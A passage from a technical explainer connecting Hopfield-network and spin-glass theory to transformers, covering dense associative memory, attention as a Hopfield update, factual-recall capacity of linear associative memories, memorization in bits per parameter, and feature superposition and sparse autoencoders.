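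Other models give the correlations a more realistic form. In real data, a few directions account for much of the variation, and the variance along successive directions falls off roughly as a power law. Physicists can generate random data with the same property and solve the resulting learning problem. Some researchers argue that this power law causes the power-law fall in a language model's loss as its size or training data grows. Models of data with parts inside parts were still rudimentary when Mézard wrote in 2023. One early result showed that an associative memory for simple hierarchical patterns is equivalent to a layered network whose first layers process the small details.

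The networks have also become more realistic. *Thinking of Neural Networks Like a Physicist* (Sandbrink, Sarao Mannelli and Krzakala, 2026) explains the theory of networks with one hidden layer, both when only the output weights learn and when all the weights do. Groups around Zdeborová, Krzakala and Barbier have gone further, solving simplified attention layers and networks with several trained layers. These solutions mostly still assume Gaussian inputs and a random teacher, so they improve the realism of the network more than that of the data.

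## Associative memory inside the transformer

A transformer can retrieve information from the text it is processing, through attention, and from its weights, which store what it learned in training, such as which country a city is in. Researchers describe both as associative memory. The attention formula matches one step of a modern Hopfield network. Recalling facts from the weights is closer to using a matrix that maps cues to answers, an idea from 1972. Researchers have recently used spin-glass methods to predict exactly how many facts such a matrix can hold.

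### Higher powers

The squared overlaps in Hopfield's energy give a lot of weight to patterns that resemble the state only by accident, and above 0.138 patterns per neuron their crosstalk drowns out the right one. Krotov and Hopfield (2016), in *Dense Associative Memory for Pattern Recognition*, replaced the square with a higher power k:

E = −Σₐ ( Σᵢ ξᵢᵃ sᵢ )ᵏ.

With 1,000 neurons, the inner sum is 1,000 for a pattern that matches the state and typically around 32 for an unrelated one. The matching pattern's term is therefore about 1,000 times as large as an unrelated pattern's when k = 2, and about a million times as large when k = 4. Networks with such energies are called *dense associative memories* or modern Hopfield networks.

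The capacity follows from the same signal-and-crosstalk argument as before. If the network is in a stored pattern and one neuron flips, that pattern's term raises the energy by Nᵏ − (N − 2)ᵏ, or about 2kNᵏ⁻¹. The other P patterns change the energy by a random amount with a variance of about 4k²(2k − 3)!! P Nᵏ⁻¹, where (2k − 3)!! is the product of the odd numbers up to 2k − 3. The squared signal divided by this variance is

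Nᵏ⁻¹ / ( (2k − 3)!! P ),

so the error rate stays the same if P grows in proportion to Nᵏ⁻¹. The feedback that lowers the capacity of the pairwise network vanishes for k above 2 as the network grows, as Ota and Taki show. The table gives capacities for 1,000 neurons, from Ota and Taki's equations if a few neurons may be wrong, and from Krotov and Hopfield's estimate for perfect recall.

| Power k | Patterns, a few wrong neurons | Patterns, no errors |
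|---|---|---|
| 2 | 138 | 72 |
| 4 | 13 million | 4.8 million |
| 6 | 167 billion | 77 billion |

This scaling was known before 2016. Bhattacharjee and Martin (2025), in *Accuracy and capacity of Modern Hopfield networks with synaptic noise*, credit earlier work by Baldi and Venkatesh, among others, on networks in which groups of k neurons interact. They also show that the scaling survives when noise alters the interactions or a random share of them is missing, although the number of patterns the network can store falls by a constant factor.

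The gain per connection is much smaller than the gain per neuron. Multiplying out the fourth power gives a coupling for every group of four neurons, and 1,000 neurons form about 41 billion such groups. Storing 13 million patterns of 1,000 bits each therefore works out to about 0.3 bits per coupling, roughly the same as in the pairwise network, which has 500,000 couplings.

A higher power can also separate states that a pairwise energy cannot. The Boltzmann machine needed a hidden unit to learn the four patterns of three units in which an even number are on. If a network stores these four patterns with k = 2, all eight states have an energy of −12. With k = 3, the energy is 24s₁s₂s₃, which is −24 for the four stored patterns and +24 for the others.

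Demircigil, Heusel and colleagues (2017), in *On a model of associative memory with huge storage capacity*, replaced the power with an exponential. They proved that the number of patterns can then grow exponentially with the number of neurons, while the basins of attraction stay almost as large as in the standard model. Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, give the limit as 2^(N/2) patterns, where the basins vanish. Around that number, random patterns also start to coincide. 2^(N/2) patterns form about 2^(N−1) pairs, and each pair is identical with probability 2^(−N), so the expected number of identical pairs is about one half.

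### From an energy to attention

Ramsauer and colleagues wanted a Hopfield network that could serve as a layer in a deep network, so they let the state s be a vector of d real numbers instead of spins. The stored patterns x₁, x₂, … are also vectors. Leaving out constants, the energy is

E(s) = −(1/β) ln Σₐ exp(β xₐ·s) + ½ s·s.

The first term is low when s points in the same direction as a stored pattern, and the second stops s from growing without limit. The number β sets how sharply the network prefers the best match, like an inverse temperature. An update that never raises this energy follows in three steps:

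1. The slope of the first term at the current state is −Σₐ pₐxₐ, where pₐ = exp(βxₐ·s) / Σ_b exp(βx_b·s). These weights are the softmax of the scores βxₐ·s.
2. The first term curves downwards everywhere, so its tangent plane at the current state never lies below it. Replacing the term with this plane turns the energy into a simple bowl, which touches the true energy at the current state and lies on or above it everywhere else.
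3. The bottom of the bowl is at Σₐ pₐxₐ. Moving there lowers the bowl's height or leaves it unchanged, and the true energy at the new point is no higher than the bowl.

The update is therefore

new s = Σₐ pₐ xₐ.

An attention head does nearly the same calculation. It multiplies each token's vector by three weight matrices to get a *query*, a *key* and a *value*. To compute the output for one token, it takes the dot products of that token's query with the keys, divides them by √d, and applies a softmax to get the weights for an average of the values. This is exactly the Hopfield update if the query is the state, the keys are the stored patterns, the values equal the keys and β is 1/√d.

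Suppose the stored patterns are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, 0), and the state starts at (0.8, 0.3). With β = 10, the softmax weights are 0.993, 0.007 and almost zero, so one update gives (0.993, 0.007), very close to the first pattern. With β = 1, the weights are 0.55, 0.34 and 0.11, and one update gives (0.44, 0.34). Repeated updates converge to (0, 0.44), a blend of all three patterns. In general, the network can settle near one pattern, near the average of a group of similar patterns, or near the average of all of them.

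Ramsauer and colleagues found that attention heads in the first layers of a transformer mostly average over all tokens, while heads in higher layers average over only some of them. Such blends would count as false memories in Hopfield's original network, but they can be useful in a transformer, for instance for summarizing a passage.

Attention with the standard factor of 1/√d is also fairly soft. Suppose each key consists of 64 random numbers with a variance of 1, and the query equals one of the keys. The matching token has a score of about 64/√64 = 8, while the other scores follow a bell curve with variance 1. The match contributes e⁸ ≈ 2,981 to the softmax and each other token about 1.65 on average, so some 1,800 other tokens together get as much attention as the match. With 128 numbers per key, about 50,000 other tokens are needed to equal the match. A model can learn to sharpen its attention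 by increasing the query and key weights.

The guaranteed capacity of these networks grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but it can be small when there are few dimensions. In one example from Ramsauer and colleagues, with 75 dimensions and a failure probability of 0.1 percent, their formula guarantees only about 11 patterns. This is a lower bound, so the true number may be much higher.

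### What sets the scale and what sets the stability

Ota and Taki place the pairwise, higher-power and attention networks in one family, which Krotov and Hopfield had introduced. Each network has a visible layer, which holds the state, and a hidden layer with one neuron per stored pattern. A hidden neuron measures how well the state matches its pattern. Each layer has a function that determines how its neurons respond.

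The hidden layer's function determines how the number of stored patterns grows with N: as Nᵏ⁻¹ for a power k, and exponentially for a softmax. The visible layer affects whether a recalled pattern is stable. If the visible neurons can take any continuous values whose squares have a fixed sum, a network with k = 2 stores nothing. Its crosstalk is as strong as that of a network with ±1 neurons at the same degree of freezing, but every blend of two perpendicular patterns with the right length has the same energy as the patterns themselves, so the patterns don't have separate energy valleys. Restricting the neurons to ±1 rules out these blends. With k = 4, the continuous network can store patterns, but only three quarters as many as the ±1 network.

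For the attention network, Ota and Taki assume e^(αN) patterns whose entries are drawn from a bell curve. A pattern's overlap with itself is about N, and its largest overlap with any other pattern is about √(2α) N. The two are equal at α = 1/2. Above that, the second is larger, and sharper attention cannot change this because it multiplies both overlaps by the same factor. If attention is too soft, recall fails at a smaller α, because a huge number of weak matches add up, as with the 1,800 tokens above.

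The calculation is the same as for the *random energy model*, a simplified spin glass in which every state has an independent random energy. It also shows that exponential capacities depend on the type of pattern. In a network with a power k, crosstalk is the sum of many small contributions and follows a bell curve for almost any type of random pattern. At an exponential load, the outcome depends on rare coincidences, and the limit of 1/2 disappears if all patterns have the same length. The definition of capacity also matters more at this load. *The Exponential Capacity of Dense Associative Memories* (2023) defines one threshold for recalling a typical pattern and another for recalling every pattern, and Ota and Taki note that the second is lower.

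### How far the match goes

Attention developed independently of this theory. Ramsauer and colleagues trace it to *memory networks*, which in 2014 looked up the stored vector with the largest score. A 2015 version replaced this hard choice with a softmax so that backpropagation could train it, and the transformer followed in 2017. Its designers wanted a trainable lookup, and the result had the same equation as a Hopfield update.

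The equivalence also holds only under conditions that trained transformers do not meet. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states that attention matches the Hopfield update when the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, so that they leave their inputs unchanged. Ramsauer and colleagues include query and key matrices and multiply the result by a further matrix, which makes the values a function of the keys. To get the transformer's formula, they replace the product of the key matrix and this further matrix with an independent value matrix.

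That last replacement removes the guarantee that the energy falls. Suppose the keys are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and each has the other as its value. With sharp attention, a state near (1, 0) moves close to (0, 1), then back to (1, 0), and keeps alternating. No energy can fall at every step of such a cycle. The same is true of two neurons whose weights to each other have opposite signs.

Other differences remain even if the values match the keys. A Hopfield network repeats its update until it settles, whereas a transformer applies each layer once and adds the result to the residual stream. Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update is enough when the patterns are well separated, but this result applies better to heads that pick out a single token than to heads that average over many. A Hopfield network also keeps its memories fixed while its state changes. A transformer computes both its queries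 and its keys from the token representations, which change at every layer.

One could build a layer that does lower an energy. Suppose the score of a token y for the state s is s·My, where M is a matrix of weights. The gradient of the energy then fixes the value as My, so the layer has no separate value weights to train. Bhattacharjee and Martin list *energy transformers* among the designs that grew out of modern Hopfield networks.

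Looser uses of the theory have produced practical gains. Ramsauer and colleagues built trainable Hopfield layers that improved on the best previous results in three of four tests of classifying a whole collection of items. Ordinary attention corresponds to hidden neurons that respond instantly. In *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, Masumura and Taki (2025) gave these neurons a delay, so that each layer uses a running average of its own attention scores and those of earlier layers.

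This change adds no trainable weights. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, it lowered perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 22.9 to 20.7. In a more modern LLaMA-type model, the improvement on the same text was much smaller, from 14.5 to 14.3. Masumura and Taki attribute the gains mainly to keeping the vectors of different tokens from becoming too similar in deep layers. They also let the Hopfield network's two weight matrices differ, and point out that this breaks the proof that the energy decreases. The theory thus suggested a useful design that does not rely on the energy.

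### Facts as keys and values

Between its attention layers, a transformer has *feed-forward layers*, which process each token separately. Each feed-forward layer multiplies the token's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. One can read each row of the first matrix as a key and the corresponding column of the second as a value. The better the token's vector matches a key, the more of that key's value the layer adds to the residual stream.

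Krotov and Hopfield had already described a similar correspondence. One update of a dense memory with power k acts like a network with one hidden layer whose neurons raise their input to the power k − 1. The common ReLU neuron therefore corresponds to k = 2. In their experiments on handwritten digits, networks with small k learned features that many digits share, while networks with large k learned prototypes of whole digits. A transformer's feed-forward layers have separate keys and values, so they return a paired item and need not complete the cue.

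*Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory* (Barnfield, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that trained models work this way. Mor Geva and colleagues (2021) observed this in feed-forward layers, and Alberto Bietti and colleagues (2023) in attention weights. Eshaan Nichani and colleagues (2024) showed theoretically that a one-layer transformer can solve a factual recall task in which the number of facts grows in proportion to the model's parameter count, apart from logarithmic factors.

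Kevin Meng and colleagues used the same view in 2022 to locate and edit facts in GPT models. They corrupted the model's representation of a subject, such as the name of a building, and then restored individual activations to see which ones brought back the right answer. The results suggested that the facts were stored in feed-forward layers in the middle of the network.

The simplest edit treats one weight matrix W as the memory. If the cue v should produce a new answer u instead of Wv, one adds

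(u − Wv) vᵀ / (v·v).

The output for v is then exactly u. For another cue v′ of the same length, the edit changes the output by the same vector as for v, multiplied by the cosine of the angle between v and v′. For two random cues in 1,000 dimensions this cosine is typically about 0.03, so one edit hardly disturbs unrelated facts. It affects similar cues more, and the disturbances from many edits add up, which is crosstalk again. A successful edit does not prove that the original fact was stored in the edited layer, because a strong enough change in one place can override information from elsewhere.

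### How many associations fit in a matrix

The matrix memory in this picture is older than the spin-glass models of 1975. In 1972 Teuvo Kohonen described a memory for pairs of vectors, a key vᵢ and a target uᵢ, that adds up their outer products:

W = Σᵢ uᵢ vᵢᵀ.

Hopfield's Hebbian rule is the same sum with each pattern as both key and target. To recall a target, one multiplies W by a key and compares the result with all n targets. The score of target j for key i is uⱼ·Wvᵢ, and recall succeeds if, for every key, the correct target has the highest score.

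Barnfield and colleagues proved how many random pairs a d × d matrix can hold if one may choose its entries in the best possible way. Above d² = 2n ln n, a matrix that recalls all n pairs almost always exists in high dimensions. Below it, almost never. A rough argument gives the same formula:

1. If all the vectors have a length of about 1, the correct score is about 1.
2. The score of a wrong target is a sum of about n random terms, each with variance 1/d². It follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ = √n/d.
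3. The largest of n such scores is about σ√(2 ln n).
4. Recall is possible until this reaches 1, which happens when d² = 2n ln n.

For d = 1,000 the matrix has a million entries, and the formula gives about 46,500 pairs. Real matrices of this size hold more. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that replaces 2 ln n with 2 ln n − 3 ln ln n, which raises the number to about 67,000, though smaller corrections are still unknown. Fitting the transition points in their simulations gives a coefficient of −2.97 for the ln ln n term, close to the conjectured −3.

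Kohonen's sum does not reach this limit. The argument above describes a typical key, but the worst of n keys has a correct score that is too low by about σ√(2 ln n), and its best competitor can be as far above average. The condition becomes 1 = 2σ√(2 ln n), or d² = 8n ln n, so the sum can store only about 13,200 pairs at d = 1,000. To close the gap, Barnfield and colleagues store the pairs in most of the dimensions and reserve a small share to correct the few keys that would otherwise fail.

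For the other direction, they use the conditions that the matrix has to satisfy, each of which says that a certain weighted sum of its entries is positive. Below the threshold, one can almost always multiply the conditions by positive numbers so that the weighted sums cancel completely when added. No matrix can then satisfy every condition, because the total would have to be both zero and positive.

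Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, used Gardner's method to predict the same threshold, calculating the volume of matrices that recall every pair. The recall conditions are hard to treat together because all the keys share one set of targets, so they gave each key its own random set of wrong targets. Any fixed matrix then gets a given key right with probability 1/n, and all n keys right with probability n⁻ⁿ, or e^(−n ln n). Since the matrix has d² adjustable entries, this suggests a limit where n ln n is a fixed fraction of d². The replica calculation gives a fraction of 1/2.

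Gardner's result for perceptrons with a margin κ helps explain this value. For large κ, a perceptron can fit about 1/κ² examples per weight. Here the correct score must exceed the largest of n competitors, which amounts to a margin of about √(2 ln n). A model with d² weights can therefore hold d²/(2 ln n) pairs. Simulations with shared and separate targets gave almost identical results. Barnfield and colleagues had independently conjectured the same threshold and later proved it for shared targets in a revision of their paper. In this case, the physicists' method carried over directly from perceptrons to a model of factual recall.

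The calculation also shows that the best matrix leaves the wrong scores almost unchanged and raises each correct score just above its largest competitor, whereas Kohonen's sum raises some correct scores far more than necessary and others too little. Giorlandino and colleagues solved the case in which W is the product of two smaller matrices as well. At a quarter of the full rank, the product has half as many weights and achieves 62 percent of the full load n ln n/d². Claude Opus 5.5, an AI model, wrote the first version of their proof for this case.

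The factor ln n arises because the correct target must rank first. In an intermediate layer, ranking near the top may be enough, since later layers can refine the choice. For this weaker goal, Barnfield and colleagues derive a critical load that is again Gardner's formula, with κ now the average of the highest scores. If the correct target must beat the average of the top 1 percent of its competitors, κ is 2.67 and a matrix with d = 1,000 can hold about 123,000 pairs. The share of failures approaches zero as d grows.

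These theorems assume random vectors. Giorlandino and colleagues show that correlations between the coordinates of Gaussian vectors do not change the threshold, as long as the vectors vary in every direction. But in a language model, the vectors for related facts resemble one another, and training adjusts the vectors as well as the matrix.

### Bits per parameter

One can compare such memories by how many bits they store per weight. Identifying one of 46,500 targets takes 15.5 bits, so the best matrix with d = 1,000 stores about 0.72 bits per weight, while Kohonen's sum stores about 0.18. Gardner's perceptron stores two random binary labels per weight, or 2 bits.

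For language models, capacity has to be measured experimentally. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) reports that Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li trained transformers on synthetic facts and found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter. How much a model learns also depends on how often each fact appears in its training. The same paper cites an estimate by Lu and colleagues that memorizing all the facts in the Wikidata database would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data.

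In *How much do language models memorize?* (2025), Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues trained small GPT-2-type models on random data, which has no general rules that a model could learn instead of memorizing. Each sequence had 64 tokens drawn at random from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. A model that has memorized a sequence assigns it a high probability, which lets a standard compression method encode it in fewer bits. The total number of bits saved across the data set measures how much the model has memorized.

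As the data set grew, the amount of data the model stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. A model with 6.9 million parameters stored 25 million bits, equivalent to about 36,000 complete sequences. Doubling the precision of each weight from 16 to 32 bits raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter, so most of the added precision stored no additional data. These values are lower bounds on capacity because training may not find the best weights.

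Newer measurements differ widely. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) used the method of Morris and colleagues, but with random labels instead of random sequences, and found 0.78 bits per parameter. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) tested adapters, small sets of extra weights trained while the original model stays fixed. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, an adapter stored at least 2.00 bits per parameter.

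| Memory | Stored items | Bits per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| Kohonen's matrix (theory) | random pairs | 0.18 |
| Best possible matrix (theory) | random pairs | 0.72 |
| Perceptron (theory) | random labels | 2 |
| Small transformers | random labels | 0.78 |
| Transformers, Allen-Zhu and Li | synthetic facts | about 2 |
| Adapter on Qwen2.5-1.5B | random sequences | at least 2.00 |
| GPT-2-type models, Morris and colleagues | random sequences | 3.5 to 3.8 |

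The agreement between some of these numbers is probably a coincidence. The theoretical values are limits for the best possible weights of a single neuron or matrix, while the measurements depend on the task, the training time and the counting method. The experiments do support the claim that capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. The same is true of the perceptron and, up to a logarithmic factor, of the number of pairs a matrix can store.

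A capacity of a few bits per parameter is small compared with the training data of a large model. Morris and colleagues mention a model with 8 billion parameters and about 7 terabytes of training text. At 3.6 bits per parameter, it could store 3.6 gigabytes, or about one two-thousandth of that text. This estimate extrapolates from experiments with random data on models of at most 20 million parameters.

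## Interference between features that share a layer

A language model's residual stream typically has a few thousand dimensions, yet the model can distinguish far more people, places and topics than that. Interpretability researchers call such properties *features* and usually assume that each one has a direction, along which the layer's activity vector extends further the more strongly the feature is present. But in d dimensions, at most d directions can be perpendicular to one another. According to the *superposition* hypothesis, a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that overlap. Reading out one feature then also picks up a little of every other active feature whose direction overlaps with it, a form of crosstalk called interference.

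Researchers proposed the superposition hypothesis to explain *polysemantic* neurons, which respond to several unrelated things. Such neurons are weak evidence by themselves, because superposition depends on the angles between feature directions. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give the example of two features with perpendicular directions, each aligned with one neuron. Rotating both directions by 45 degrees makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions are still perpendicular and the features do not interfere.

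### A narrow layer for sparse features

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained very small networks to squeeze n features through a layer with fewer than n dimensions and then recover them. The input x lists the strengths of the features, most of which are zero. The network computes

h = Wx,  x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b),

where column wᵢ of W is the direction of feature i, b is a list of biases, and ReLU, a *rectifier*, replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts W and b to bring x′ close to x, and errors in important features count for more.

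Without the rectifier, the best solution is to represent the d most important features and drop the rest. The rectifier changes this if features are rarely active. Suppose two features share one dimension, with directions +1 and −1, so that h = x₁ − x₂. The network recovers the first feature as ReLU(h) and the second as ReLU(−h), which is correct unless both are active. If each has strength 1 when active and is active 5 percent of the time, independently of the other, the average squared error is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005. Keeping one feature and always outputting zero for the other gives an error of 0.05. The rectifier is essential here because, as Shi and colleagues show, no linear readout of h explains more than half the variance of either feature, however rare the features are.

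The rectifier generally removes negative crosstalk, and a negative bias also removes small amounts of positive crosstalk. Both work only while few features are active. If three features are represented by directions 120 degrees apart in a plane, the network can recover any one of them exactly when it is active alone. If all three are equally active, they cancel out and give the same zero vector as an input with no active features.

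Elhage and colleagues drew a phase diagram for two features in one dimension, varying how often the features were active and how important the second was relative to the first. Depending on these two quantities, the second feature was not represented, had the dimension to itself, or shared it with the first. At each boundary, two arrangements have the same loss, and the best solution jumps from one to the other. They call any such jump a phase change, whereas physicists also require the limit of infinite size.

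In a larger version with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the directions formed tetrahedra, triangles, opposite pairs and pentagons, in which each feature takes up 3/4, 2/3, 1/2 and 2/5 of a dimension, respectively. This resembles the Thomson problem, which asks how to arrange electrons on a sphere so that their energy is lowest. Elhage and colleagues suspected that these shapes were partly a peculiarity of the toy model. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, repeated some of the experiments and found that the phase diagrams looked quite different with other activation functions. Later work has moved on to large layers with many features active at once, where the average overlap matters more than the exact shape.

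### From partial to full representation

Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same kind of network at different widths d on n = 10,000 equally important features. Each feature was active independently with probability 0.005, so the average number of active features, E, was 50. Active features had random strengths between 0 and 2.

In narrow layers, the features split into two groups. In one group, all the direction vectors had nearly the same length, and in the other they had almost no length, which means the network ignored those features. All features have the same statistics, so only accidents of training can decide which ones it ignores. To count the represented features, Guo and colleagues used

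r = (Σ |wᵢ|²)² / Σ |wᵢ|⁴.

If 4,000 vectors have the same length and the other 6,000 are zero, r is 4,000. The order parameter is r/n, which grows with the width and reaches 1 continuously at a critical width. Beyond that width, every feature has a vector of about the same length. Superposition occurs on both sides of the transition because r is always larger than d.

The theory starts from the crosstalk. When the network reads out feature i, each other active feature j adds its strength times the overlap between the two directions. Guo and colleagues treat the sum as Gaussian noise with a mean of zero and a variance of

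(4/3) Eᵣ (r − d) / (d(r − 1)).

Eᵣ is the number of active features among the represented ones, and 4/3 is the mean squared strength of an active feature. The remaining factor is the smallest possible mean squared overlap between r vectors of equal length in d dimensions, which follows from a bound Lloyd Welch published in 1974. When r is much larger than d, this factor is close to 1/d, the value for random directions. If a layer with 1,000 dimensions represents all 10,000 features, the variance is about 0.06, so the noise is typically about a quarter of the average strength of an active feature.

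For very sparse features, the critical width follows from weighing the cost of representing a feature against the cost of ignoring it:

1. On average, 9,950 inactive features also receive crosstalk, and a negative bias has to keep them at zero. Its best size is about √(2 ln(n/E)) standard deviations of the crosstalk.
2. This bias also weakens the active features. Longer direction vectors make up for part of the loss, and the squared error that remains is a quarter of the squared bias, or (2E/3d) ln(n/E) for each active feature.
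3. Ignoring an active feature costs 4/3, its mean squared strength.
4. Representing one more feature also adds crosstalk to all the others, which doubles its cost. It pays off only if (4E/3d) ln(n/E) is less than 4/3, which means d > E ln(n/E).

For E = 50 active features out of n = 10,000, E ln(n/E) is 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265. The trained networks represented every feature at widths of 350 and above. When Guo and colleagues varied E, the critical width grew roughly in proportion to E ln(n/E).

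The formula's constant factor is less reliable. It happens to equal 1 for strengths between 0 and 2. If all active features had the same strength, the formula would give a critical width of zero, but in the experiments, making the strengths more equal raised the critical width. A numerical version of the theory, without the approximations for very sparse features, reproduces this trend.

Far below the critical width, the loss comes mostly from ignored features and is about 4E/(3n), almost regardless of width. Far above it, the loss comes from crosstalk and is about (2E²/(3nd)) ln(n/E), so it falls as 1/d. Doubling E from 50 to 100 doubles the loss in the narrow layer and multiplies it by about 3.5 in the wide one. The Gaussian approximation slightly overestimates the loss in wide layers because only positive crosstalk gets past the rectifier, and training arranges the directions so that large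 positive values are rarer than under a Gaussian distribution.

The transition is sharp only in the limit where E and d are large but much smaller than n. Physicists also expect the order parameter to fluctuate more near a continuous transition. Guo and colleagues compared ten training runs at each of several widths and found only a mild increase in the spread of r/n below the transition, and no peak in the relative spread of the loss. The evidence for a transition is therefore the curve of r/n and the two loss regimes.

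Some real features are active more often than others. The network drops the rarest first, and it needs a larger width to represent them all than it would if they were equally common. If the frequency of a feature falls as a power of its rank, the represented and dropped features form distinct groups only up to an exponent of about 1. Above that, the lengths of the feature vectors vary continuously, with no clear transition. Token frequencies in text have an exponent close to 1, so language may be near the point where the distinction disappears.

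### Hopfield networks and compressed sensing

The theory treats the sum of many small overlaps as Gaussian noise, as in a Hopfield network, except that only the active features contribute to the noise, rather than all the stored patterns. Ten thousand features in 1,000 dimensions give a load of 10, more than 70 times the Hopfield capacity of 0.138, but only about 50 of them interfere at a time.

The toy model also reads out its features only once, so errors can't feed back and amplify the crosstalk as they do in a Hopfield network. Its transition comes from training, which drops some features when the layer can't represent them all, whereas an overloaded Hopfield network loses all its patterns at once.

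The toy model's weights store only a direction for each feature, not complete patterns. The layer represents whatever combination of features the current input contains.

Guo and colleagues took the order parameter, the mean-field approximation and the large-system limit from statistical physics, and they use all three in their technical sense. But their calculation doesn't use replicas or average over quenched disorder, and they cite neither Hopfield nor any work on spin glasses. Elhage and colleagues don't cite Hopfield or spin-glass research either. Their closest link to that research is a citation of a 2012 review of compressed sensing by Surya Ganguli and Haim Sompolinsky. Sompolinsky had helped calculate the capacity of the Hopfield network.

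The more important source is *compressed sensing*, the branch of signal processing that studies how many linear measurements are needed to reconstruct a list of n numbers when only k of them are nonzero. David Donoho, Emmanuel Candès and others showed in 2006 that on the order of k ln(n/k) random measurements are enough. The logarithm reflects the number of ways to choose which k numbers are nonzero. There are about e³¹² ways to choose 50 features out of 10,000, and k ln(n/k) = 50 × ln 200 ≈ 265 accounts for most of that exponent.

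Elhage and colleagues had already used a result from compressed sensing to bound the number of features their toy model could recover. The bound requires the model's width to be at least a constant times E ln(n/E). Guo and colleagues found the same dependence in trained models, even though the toy model differs from compressed sensing. It decodes with a single rectified layer, which is much weaker than the optimization algorithms used in compressed sensing, but it can learn its feature directions and leave some features out.

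The width a layer needs depends on the type of decoder. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that has to recover every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as k². The toy model needs less width because it has a rectifier and because only its average error counts, so it can fail on some combinations.

The crosstalk calculation thus uses the same mathematics, derived separately. But the description of the result, in terms of an order parameter and two phases, came from physics.

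### Which side of the transition are language models on?

Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, tested the 1/d law on the OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models, which range from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and used its vector in the output matrix as the feature's direction. The mean squared overlap between these vectors fell roughly as 1/d. After subtracting a constant part of the loss, which could come from the inherent unpredictability of text, they found that the rest fell as d to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. For the Chinchilla models, they inferred an exponent of −0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

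These exponents, though close to −1, are weak evidence that superposition causes the decline. Random vectors also have a mean squared overlap of 1/d, so an untrained output matrix could show the same trend. Larger models are also deeper, and Liu and colleagues have to assume that the loss from limited depth falls at a similar rate. They cite another theory that predicts a 1/width law from averaging over many noisy parts that perform the same task, though they consider it relevant mainly to models with more parameters than necessary.

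Tokens are also an easy case. If only one of 50,000 tokens is active at a time, E ln(n/E) is about 11, far below the width of any of these models. The concepts inside a model are a harder case because nobody knows how many there are. Sparse autoencoders, the main tool for finding them, can provide an estimate.

A *sparse autoencoder* is a separate network that expands a layer's activity vector into a much larger number of units, then reconstructs the vector as a weighted sum of directions, one per unit. The expansion reverses the toy model's compression of many features into a few dimensions. A penalty on the units' activity keeps most of them at zero. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained such autoencoders, with up to 34 million units, on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet. They found units that respond to the Golden Gate Bridge in text and in images,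 and others that respond to errors in code. On average, fewer than 300 units were active per token.

About 65 percent of the units in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which leaves around 12 million active units. With 300 active features out of 12 million, E ln(n/E) is about 3,200. Anthropic has not published the width of Claude 3 Sonnet, but widths of several thousand are common in large models, so by this estimate such a model could be on either side of the transition. The estimate is also very rough, because the researchers chose the number of units and the formula assumes that all features are equally common.

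More direct evidence comes from narrow models trained to imitate a larger one. Guo and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nilesh Sarkar and Dawar Jyoti Deka in which the loss of such models stopped falling at a floor when their width was below a critical value proportional to E ln(n/E). Sarkar and Deka attribute this floor to features the narrow models had dropped.

Comparisons between networks also fit the superposition hypothesis. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that standard similarity measures depend on the directions in which layers represent features. Two layers with 1,000 dimensions that represent the same 10,000 features in independent random directions would score only about 0.09 out of 1. In pretrained vision and language models, the features that autoencoders extracted were more alike than the raw activity.

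### What interference means for sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder has the same tradeoff as the toy model. A high threshold keeps crosstalk from activating the wrong units but also hides weak features. Measuring how well an activity vector lines up with a known direction, such as one associated with deception, can also be misleading, because unrelated features may have overlapping directions.

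If a model is below its critical width, some features have no direction at all, and no autoencoder can find them in that layer. But when an autoencoder has no unit for a feature, the feature may still have a direction that the autoencoder failed to learn. In Claude 3 Sonnet, the reconstructions explained at least 65 percent of the variance in the layer's activity, and the rest could include features that the autoencoders did not capture. A large share of the autoencoders' units were inactive, but this does not show that the model had no more features to find, since Templeton and colleagues expected better training to reduce that share.

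An autoencoder can score well on tests without having found the right directions. Shi and colleagues cite Korznikov and colleagues (2026), who found that autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from their random starting values scored almost as well on several tests as fully trained ones. An autoencoder can also split one feature of the network into several units. Changing a unit's activity and observing the effect on the output is a stronger test than describing in words what activates it. Templeton and colleagues changed the model's behaviour this way, but said they had no rigorous method for checking whether their features capture the model's computations.

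### Objections to the feature picture

All of this assumes that a network's activity consists of separate features, and nobody has a satisfactory definition of a feature. Elhage and colleagues considered defining it as any function of the input, but that would also admit arbitrary mixtures such as "cat plus car". Limiting features to concepts people understand would exclude any that a model learns but people don't yet understand. They settled on properties to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admitted that this definition is slightly circular. The definition is also hard to apply to a feature that researchers have seen only in superposition.

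The theory of Guo and colleagues depends entirely on the assumption that features are directions, which may not hold. A network could in principle store two numbers in one by rounding the first to a coarse grid and adding the second as a small offset. Elhage and colleagues thought such codes unlikely to be widespread, because they are hard to learn and take many neurons to decode.

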